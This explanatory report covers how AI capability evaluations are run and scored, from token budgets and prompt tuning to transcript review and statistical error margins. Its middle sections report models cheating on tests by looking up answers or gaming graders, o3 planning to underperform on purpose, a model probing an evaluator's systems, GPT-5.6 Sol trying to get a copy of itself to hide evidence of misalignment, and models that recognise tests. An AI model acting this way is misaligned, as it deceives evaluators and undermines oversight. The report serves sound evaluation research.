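AISI found that agents need more compute for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The cap therefore affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task the model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the leading models on AISI's hacking challenges, the horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An official relying on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

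Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks. Model X solves most of what it can solve quickly, and model Y starts slowly but keeps making progress. If $B$ is the budget in millions of tokens, let their scores between 1 and 50 million be

$$S_X = 40 + 4\log_{10}B, \qquad S_Y = 34 + 14\log_{10}B.$$

| Budget per task | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 34% |
| 2.5 million | 42% | 40% |
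| 10 million | 44% | 48% |
| 50 million | 47% | 58% |

The lines cross at about 4 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 2.5 million would rank X first, and one with a cap of 50 million would rank Y first by 11 points, even if both treated the models identically and ran their tests without error. If neither published its cap, outsiders could not explain the disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards they examined gave no token budget.

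### Tuning a test without inflating the score

Some elicitation requires other techniques besides a larger computing budget. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several replies, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

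Under the protocol, researchers run the search for a good set-up as an experiment. They choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They find and fix major failures, such as an agent that can't use its tools, before refining prompts. They also record the attempts that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them, and keep information about the final test items out of the tuning.

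For this last step, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends AISI's three-way split of the items. The evaluator tries things out by hand on an exploratory set of two to five items, then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30%, the evaluation set, stays untouched until the set-up is final, and the evaluator reports the score on that set alone. With 200 items, this could mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set matters more than its share.

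Tuning prompts on the same items used for the final score inflates that score, even if nobody cheats. Suppose an evaluator tries 12 prompts that would each score 64% in the long run. Their scores on the 200 items vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these variations are independent, the best of the 12 will on average score 1.63 standard deviations above the true value, or about 69%. The evaluator will choose that prompt, but it will score only about 64% on fresh items because the extra five points came from chance.

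Evaluators also inflate scores when they read the failures and adjust the prompt to fix them. An instruction to check for hidden files might fix six tasks in the set but not help anywhere else. Agent benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this because they often have few tasks, and each failed attempt leaves a long record in which the evaluator can find many ways to improve the prompt.

The split makes the final score less precise, since each of the 50 final items is worth two points and luck can easily move the score by several points. Evaluators with a small benchmark may do better to tune on a different benchmark of the same ability and keep every item for the final score.

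METR (2024) advises evaluators to repair spurious failures even in the final run, but to leave real ones alone once they have done their best on the development items. A failure is spurious if, for example, the grader rejects a correct answer over a stray space, and real if the agent gives up too early. Many faults are harder to classify, and an evaluator who wants a high score has an incentive to call them spurious. Deciding on the categories before the final run would limit the evaluator's freedom to do so.

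### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model under the same conditions or to find the conditions in which each performs best.

1. Prompts, scaffolds and budgets change scores.
2. A gap between two scores is therefore evidence about the models only if these things were the same for both.
3. An evaluator who compares models should hold them constant.

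The results above amply support the claim that conditions change scores, but it is hard to decide what counts as "the same" conditions. Using one scaffold for every model may favor some of them, since ReAct apparently suits Opus 4.5 better than GPT-5. Giving each model the same number of tokens may mean spending more money on some than others, because companies charge different prices. McFadyen and colleagues designed their study around a shared protocol, but they ran Anthropic's models at the effort setting "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and nobody outside the companies can say whether those settings are equivalent. An evaluator can hold one quantity constant, such as tokens, dollars or hours, but usually not all of them at once.

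The case for the best conditions starts from a different idea of what the evaluator wants to know.

1. A model has a capability if some practicable set-up lets it do the task.
2. A set-up that suits one model may suit another badly.
3. Failure in a fixed set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, and the evaluator should look for conditions that suit each model.

This argument is sound, but nobody can tell when the search for the best conditions is finished. A developer may spend months adapting a scaffold to its own model and only an afternoon adapting one to a rival's. The gap between the two scores then partly reflects the difference in effort. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each model the same number of researcher hours and set-ups to try, and the same tuning items. They would then follow the same rules in searching for each model's best conditions,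 though the conditions themselves would differ.

Much of the dispute disappears once the evaluator states the claim the score has to support. A claim that Y beats X with a given scaffold and 10 million tokens requires testing both under identical conditions, whereas a claim that no well-funded attacker could get Y to do something requires testing Y under the conditions that bring out its best performance. The network takes this view, asking evaluators to always standardise scoring and to standardise the generation of answers according to the test's purpose. Its guide formally excludes agent tests, although the network expects many of the guide's practices to carry over.

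Scoring and generation are harder to separate for agents. When the scaffold tells a model that its answer was wrong and lets it try again, grading affects how the model produces its next answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised scores far more than repeated submissions without it. Two evaluators could apply the same marking scheme, as the network asks, and still get very different scores because only one told the model whether its answers were correct. Evaluators therefore need to justify feedback during a trial and the number of permitted submissions as they would any other choice about generation.

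The network's rule works well for a risk assessment such as AISI's *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An institute that limited every model to 2.5 million tokens would have concluded that none could complete the attack, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at that limit. It is therefore right to tailor the set-up to each model in this case. It is also right to tell the agent when it has succeeded, since a real attacker would notice too.

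The same institute will also want to know whether the new model is more dangerous than the last one. To compare them, it needs results from both models over the same range of budgets. Otherwise, the effect of a larger budget could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. The range may also need to include low budgets, since a novice with little money poses a different threat from a well-funded group. AISI's protocol likewise varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources. A single risk assessment can therefore require both tailored and matched conditions, run and labelled separately.

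A government department choosing between two coding agents should test each with its own scaffold, rather than make both generate answers in the same way, because staff will use the product as delivered. It should hold constant the tasks, the marking and the resource it is short of, which is probably money. It should also score each product's final answer, because staff will have no grader to pick the best of several attempts. The advice "according to purpose" is sensible here too, but the department still has to work out for itself what to hold constant.

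Suppose the two products perform like models X and Y, and an attempt costs $1 with the smallest budget and $10 with the largest. If a solved task is worth $20 to the department, X with the small budget nets an average of $7 per attempt (40% of $20, minus $1), while Y with the large budget nets $1.60. If a solved task is worth $100, Y with the large budget is the best option, netting $48 compared with $39 for X with the small budget. Y, the more capable model, is therefore the better purchase only when the work is valuable enough. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR describes a general version of this calculation, in which the user sets a value on results and on spending, then compares each agent at its own best budget.

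### Reporting a curve and what it costs

Since a score depends on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report it for a range of budgets. Suppose there are $N$ trials. Let $s_i$ be the score that trial $i$ eventually earns, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that score. The average score at a budget of $t$ tokens is then

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

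where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$ is 1 if the trial had reached its score by then and 0 if it had not. If three trials succeed after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens and a fourth never does, the score is 25% at 2 million, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million.

The evaluator needs only one set of long trials to draw the whole curve, because each trial also shows the result at every smaller cap. However, METR notes in its review that an agent that knows its budget may plan differently for a smaller one, as a person would with a day for a job instead of a week. Cutting a 50-million-token trial off at 2.5 million might therefore understate what the agent would have achieved if it had expected to stop there. METR does not know how large this effect is. Separate trials at 2.5 and 10 million tokens would show it. On tasks that the model never solves, together they would use only a quarter as many tokens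 as the trials at 50 million.

The long trials are the main expense. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per trial on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, five trials on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a national institute can easily afford. However, a limit of 5 million tokens would have been enough for most of the successes. Success grows with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds only the same gain as the one before.

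Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by looking at cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. With a tiny budget, this figure is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a buyer. A risk assessor may have to test larger budgets, because an attacker who needs only one success may not care about the average cost.

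Spending on agents can rise without the agents becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A curve that averages over short and long tasks mixes the two, so evaluators need to break it down by task length to tell them apart.

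A single score is enough when the curve flattens early, as it does on HealthBench, or when the user's budget is fixed in advance. For other cases, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which extra compute stops helping a model solve new tasks. It is also developing ways to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. These predictions will need checking against some full-length runs, because the early part of a curve can't show whether a model's score is about to level off.

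## What counts as a solved task

Evaluators A and B could report success rates of 71% and 64% from the same 200 transcripts, the full records of what the model read, wrote and did in each trial. In this example, the model solved 128 tasks as intended. In 14 more trials, the grader accepted the answer, but the transcript shows that the model had found it on a website. A counts those 14 as successes and B counts them as failures. Running the test again would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what the model did.

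Evaluators might also combine repeated attempts differently. In a study of hacking challenges, UK AISI reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. On the airline section of tau-bench, evaluators usually report the share that an agent solves every time. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task and makes five attempts, it will solve almost every task at least once, but only 17% every time. An attacker may need only one success, whereas an airline needs its agent to be right with each customer.

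Some graders also accept work that a user would not. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the choice of counting rule changed one prominent result by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release, and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which one can write as

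$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the horizon.

METR counts a trial as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it treated those trials.

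| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected and on the decision to count it as failure. The middle one lacks any data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The highest is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

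The estimate can swing this far because a small change in results on long tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks. If it also solves 50% of 16-hour tasks, the curve gives a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves 65% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon becomes 49 hours, and at 75% it becomes about 3,200 hours. If the percentage for 16-hour tasks came from only five tasks with one trial each, changing the verdict on one of them would move that percentage by 20 points.

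Estimates near the top of the suite were already uncertain before this case. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human completion times used in the measurement come from a very small and biased sample.

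Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A headline figure of 270 hours would have suggested an enormous leap. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it meant that an independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's figures, which also depend on a counting rule. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

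METR has since revised its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to find the upper limit of a model's ability. However, open-ended tasks replace an automatic check with somebody's judgement, which gives evaluators another reason to disagree about which tasks count as solved.

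### Cheating on tests

A model can cheat by looking up the answer on the internet or in a file the evaluator left accessible. It can also alter the checks that decide whether it has passed, or exploit a weakness in the scorer, for example by writing a program that handles only the cases the scorer will try.

Institutes define cheating differently, which affects how much of it they find. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts shortcuts as cheating if they fall outside the task's scope or break its rules. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator intended to measure and how the task works in practice. A model can therefore cheat by CAISI's definition without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Background*, part of the same series, says the evaluator's intent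 determines what counts as cheating, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model understood. AISI's use of the term doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent either.

AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder reports attempts in 14.1% of trials for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI searched its past transcripts for cheating that had produced a pass, and found it in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit known software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, models passed by looking up solutions in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the grader in 0.2%.

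AISI counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, while CAISI's search in 2025 counted only successes, and the two used different tasks. AISI's higher figures therefore do not mean that cheating has become more common since then. AISI and CAISI both describe their figures as lower bounds.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend and attributes differences in cheating largely to how developers train their models. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These findings are compatible, since honest work cannot succeed on an impossible task and a capable model may have more alternatives to try. A configuration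 error once made an AISI task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Evaluators' instructions can also affect cheating rates. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example from CVE-Bench, where the prompt forbade models to look up additional details. CAISI considered it legitimate to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do, so the rule would have put models that obeyed it at a disadvantage. CAISI has since rewritten the rule. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered this only from the transcripts they had published.

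### Reviewing transcripts

An evaluator has to find cheating before applying any rule to it. Asking the model is unreliable, because in AISI's experiments models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The evidence has to come from transcripts, which can run to dozens of pages each. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for reviewing them. Staff of AISI, CAISI and METR helped write the paper.

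The evaluator starts by deciding what to look for and checking that the transcripts are complete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that judging whether a shortcut was cheating requires the full instructions the model received.

Next, the evaluator reads a sample of transcripts. Random selection shows what is typical but can miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain successful cheating, as on Cybench, a random sample of 100 will include no example about 74% of the time. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest adding suspicious cases, such as successes after very few steps, or hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. The sample should include both passes and failures. When UK AISI studied 6,390 transcripts of hacking attempts, it began by reading failed trials. This was a good way to find refusals and faulty tools, but it could not have revealed an undeserved pass.

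Automated scanners then search the whole collection. Some only match keywords, which takes little computing power but misses unexpected phrasing. Others are language models that compare each transcript with written definitions and examples. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using several models at once and giving them the task's original score and intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and the published figures include cases with an average of at least 5. Another evaluator could set the threshold at 7 and report less cheating from the same transcripts.

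While developing the scanner, CAISI preferred to flag too many transcripts rather than too few. People can dismiss a false alarm when they read the transcript, but they may never open a transcript that the scanner failed to flag.

To find out how often the scanner errs, people label a sample of transcripts themselves, ideally without seeing the scanner's results. The sample has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag. One careful person is enough for a factual question, but several should label anything that calls for judgement. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which a researcher's labels were used to check a refusal scanner on 400 transcripts. The scanner chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this is weak evidence that a scanner would do as well at detecting cheating.

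Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest trials. In 1,000 trials with 50 cases of cheating, it flags 45 of them and 19 honest trials. With only three cases, about 20 of its 23 flags would be false. The evaluator can correct the overall rate using the scanner's known errors. If $q$ is the share of trials flagged, $s$ the share of cheating caught and $f$ the share of honest trials flagged, the estimated rate of cheating is

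$$\hat{\pi}=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the first case this correctly gives $(0.064-0.02)/(0.9-0.02)$, or 5%. But the formula does not show which trials involved cheating, so somebody still has to read the flagged transcripts before changing a score.

Finally, the evaluator compares passed and failed trials. Kirgis and colleagues note that if nearly all the cheating occurred in failed trials, overestimating the model is not a major concern. Reviews can also uncover faults that lower scores. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded faulty tasks from tau-bench's airline section, the average score for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

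One objection to this procedure is that using language models to check language models reintroduces the same errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their reply is convincing for open cheating but less so for disguised cheating. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results, but it can be no more confident of this than it is of its reviewers and scanners.

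### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might do worse on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and planned to answer them incorrectly. A model might also follow rules more carefully when it expects to be watched. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt included a warning about monitoring, so a low rate of cheating under that prompt would be poor evidence of how models behave unobserved.

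Evaluators often look for such awareness in the model's written reasoning. METR observed a substantial amount of it in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner that checks for signs of awareness and returns yes, no or unsure, but they list how best to detect it as an open question.

A model's stated suspicion does not prove that it changed its behaviour. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming but then gave an honest answer.

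A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so they could presumably respond to a test without mentioning that either. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action, rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classified as cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model recognises a test, and that a model which recognises one mentions it 30% of the time. A transcript without any mention lowers the chance that the model recognised the test only to 41%.

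GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could detect it. METR might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says a conventional test before release cannot rule out learned evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Models' reasoning may also become harder to read. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition could push developers towards models that do not reason in human-readable text.

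Evaluators can look for changes in behaviour directly by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. Evaluators can easily overlook such signs. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, whose error messages showed a folder named "benchmark". If the model behaves differently once the signs are gone, the evaluator has evidence that it recognised the test, without relying on what the model wrote. Unchanged behaviour does not rule out recognition, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

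### Counting, discarding or failing

Suppose the model in A and B's test cheated in the 14 disputed trials and in 20 of the 58 trials it failed. The evaluators then have three possible scores.

| Rule for trials with cheating | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count the grader's verdict | 142 of 200 (71%) | How often does the model pass by any means? |
| Discard the trial | 128 of 166 (77%) | How often does it pass when it does not cheat? |
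| Fail the trial | 128 of 200 (64%) | How often does it pass in a permitted way? |

The usual argument for counting a task as solved when a model uses an unexpected shortcut is that finding the shortcut takes ability too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. Which side is right depends on the shortcut. If a model breaks into a simulated network by a route its designers overlooked, a real attacker might do the same, but finding a published solution to the exercise won't help against a new target. Counting shortcuts also rewards models that ignore the evaluator's intentions over models that respect them.

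Discarding gives the highest score in this example because it removes more failures than successes. That score would fairly estimate honest performance on the whole test if the discarded trials were otherwise like the rest. But models may cheat mostly when they are stuck, and the remaining trials would then be easier than the whole test. METR lost some of its most informative tasks this way.

When a model takes a shortcut, counting the trial as a failure suits a buyer who needs the work done as instructed. For a risk assessment, the resulting score may be too low, since the model might also have been able to solve the task without the shortcut.

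CAISI suggests discarding trials that involve cheating when cheating is rare, and counting them as failures when it is common. This works if rare cheating is spread evenly over the test. In an estimate like METR's, a few cases on the longest tasks can change the result completely, so the evaluator also needs to check which tasks the cheating occurred on.

None of the three rules shows whether the model could have solved the task without the shortcut. To find out, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the task again. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved websites. Because these changes alter the test, earlier models have to be rerun before their scores can be compared with new ones. An institute that has no time for this can still publish the result under all three rules, as METR did.

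## Chance variation and how many runs are enough

Even if evaluators A and B use the same prompt, token budget, grader and rule for cheating, chance will probably give them different scores. They need to know how large a gap chance could produce, and that depends on what they want the score to estimate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all possible items similar to those. If B wants to check A's result on the same 200 items, both need only benchmark accuracy. A ministry that wants to know how well the model answers chemistry questions in general needs generalised accuracy.

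Generalised accuracy depends on an assumption that evaluators can rarely check. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen collection of questions. Experts instead write benchmark questions, often selecting for difficulty, so the "similar" items are those the same people might have written by the same method.

### The seven-point gap

Suppose the model always solves 108 of the 200 items, never solves 28, and has an even chance on each of the other 64. Its long-run score is 70%, and a single run differs from that only because of luck on the 64 uncertain items. If the model solves an item with probability $p$, the variance of one trial is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the chance is even and zero when the result is certain. The average of these variances over all 200 items, called the within-item variance, is 0.08.

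The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and its long-run value. With one trial per item, it is $\sqrt{0.08/200}$, or 2 points (four items). A's and B's scores each have this standard error, so the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or 2.8 points. If the scores differed only by chance, the difference would be within 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, 95% of the time. A gap of 7 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, and A and B should look for a difference in their protocols or in the systems they tested.

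They could reach the same conclusion by counting the items on which they disagree. Two runs of this model should disagree on about half of the 64 uncertain items, or 32. If A alone has a correct answer on 23 of these and B alone on nine, the gap is 14. Tossing a coin for each of the 32 disagreements would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

The conclusion depends heavily on the within-item variance, which neither evaluator can measure from a single run because one trial per item doesn't show which passes and failures were due to chance. If the variance were above about 0.13, the margin would exceed 7 points. In one of Miller's examples, the items' pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is then 0.17, which would give A and B a margin of 8 points.

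Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one trial per item, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the average score and $n$ the number of items. For A and B this gives a margin of a little over 6 points, so on a typical benchmark a seven-point gap would be only just large enough to take seriously.

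Running more trials measures the within-item variance and also reduces its effect. With $k$ trials on each item, within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$ and between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2/k}{n}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/k}{n}}.$$

The between-item variance measures how much the chance of success differs across items. In this example the total variance is 0.21, so the between-item variance is 0.13.

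| Trials per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for the gap between A and B | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

Running five trials per item cuts the margin for the gap by more than half but barely improves the estimate of generalised accuracy. Repeating an item averages out chance variation in the model's results on that item. Only adding items reduces the uncertainty that comes from which items were chosen, since a different 200 might have included 40 impossible ones instead of 28. If suitable items exist, running 1,000 different items once each would give a standard error of 1.4 points for generalised accuracy, compared with 2.7 points for running 200 items five times each.

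Because A and B tested the same model on the same items, between-item variance does not affect the comparison of their scores. If each had drawn a separate set of 200 items, the margin would have been 9 points, and a 7-point gap would have been weak evidence of a real difference. Evaluators who compare published scores without item-level results have to use this wider margin, even when the items were the same.

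Testing two models on the same items removes part of the between-item variance from the comparison, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. When scores are near 50%, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst runs one trial and ignores the pairing of items. Pairing the results item by item lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with enough repeated trials lowers it to between 2 and 4.

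Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce within-item variance, even though it might seem to require fewer runs. At temperature zero, a model that otherwise answers an item correctly 60% of the time will get it right almost every time, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time will almost always get it wrong. The variance moves from within items to between them, where repeated trials can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples.

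Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this grouping. The correction matters for generalised accuracy because another version of the test would use other passages.

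### NIST's mixed model

The simplest estimate of generalised accuracy averages the trials on each item, then uses the spread of those averages to calculate the standard error. AI 800-3 compares this with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It treats each trial as a weighted coin toss, with a weight that depends on the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty. The items' difficulties are assumed to follow a bell curve, whose width the analyst estimates from the results. In its simplest form, such a model is

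$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m-b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ solves item $i$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. Item response theory uses equations of the same form.

A model with an ability of 0.85 would solve an easy item ($b=-2$) 95% of the time, an item of average difficulty ($b=0$) 70% of the time and a hard item ($b=2$) 24% of the time. Its average over these three items is 63%, so performance on a typical item can be a poor guide to the average. The analyst estimates generalised accuracy by averaging the probability of success, $p$, over the whole bell curve of item difficulties.

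NIST tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler method but often with narrower confidence intervals. NIST also found that a common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalised accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so an evaluator who reports a significant lead needs to say which quantity it refers to.

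The mixed model also shows why two tests with the same average score may need different numbers of trials. The models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. They were more consistent across repeated trials of the same question on the table problems than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question. Repeated trials would therefore help more with the logic task, while a better estimate for the table problems would require more questions.

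On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. This is a problem for evaluators who choose "hard" questions by their labels.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The equation above, for example, assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, although one model may be strong in chemistry and another in physics. NIST points out that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and NIST's claim of greater precision applies when the statistical model fits the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It reports simulations with a related statistical model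 in which intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An evaluator with several trials per item and little statistical help may be better off with the simpler method and its wider intervals.

### Planning the number of trials

The 5.5-point margin makes A and B less likely to mistake luck for a real difference. They also need high statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. If their set-ups really differed by 7 points, they would find a significant gap only about 70% of the time with one trial per item.

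Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/k+\sigma_B^2/k}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-item variances of the two systems, and $\omega^2$ describes how much the true difference between them varies from item to item. A comparison on a fixed set of items does not include $\omega^2$. With 200 items and a within-item variance of 0.08, each evaluator then needs the following number of trials.

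| Smallest gap to detect | Trials per item | Total trials per evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1 | 200 |
| 5 points | 3 | 600 |
| 3 points | 7 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 16 | 3,200 |
| 1 point | 63 | 12,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many trials. If a trial costs $10, as in AISI's long hacking tests, detecting a three-point gap would cost each evaluator $14,000. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test what size of difference is the smallest that would matter to them.

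Running more trials makes comparisons of generalised accuracy more precise only up to a limit set by the number of items. In Miller's example with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, running ten trials instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited trials would lower it only to about 6.6. Detecting a 3-point difference would take almost 1,000 independent items, even with no within-item variance. These figures depend on assumed variances, and Wang's HumanEval figures suggest that similar models are often easier to tell apart. Even so, many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks.

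Leaderboards add the problem of multiple comparisons. Among 20 pairs of equally good models, about one pair will differ by more than its 95% margin by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

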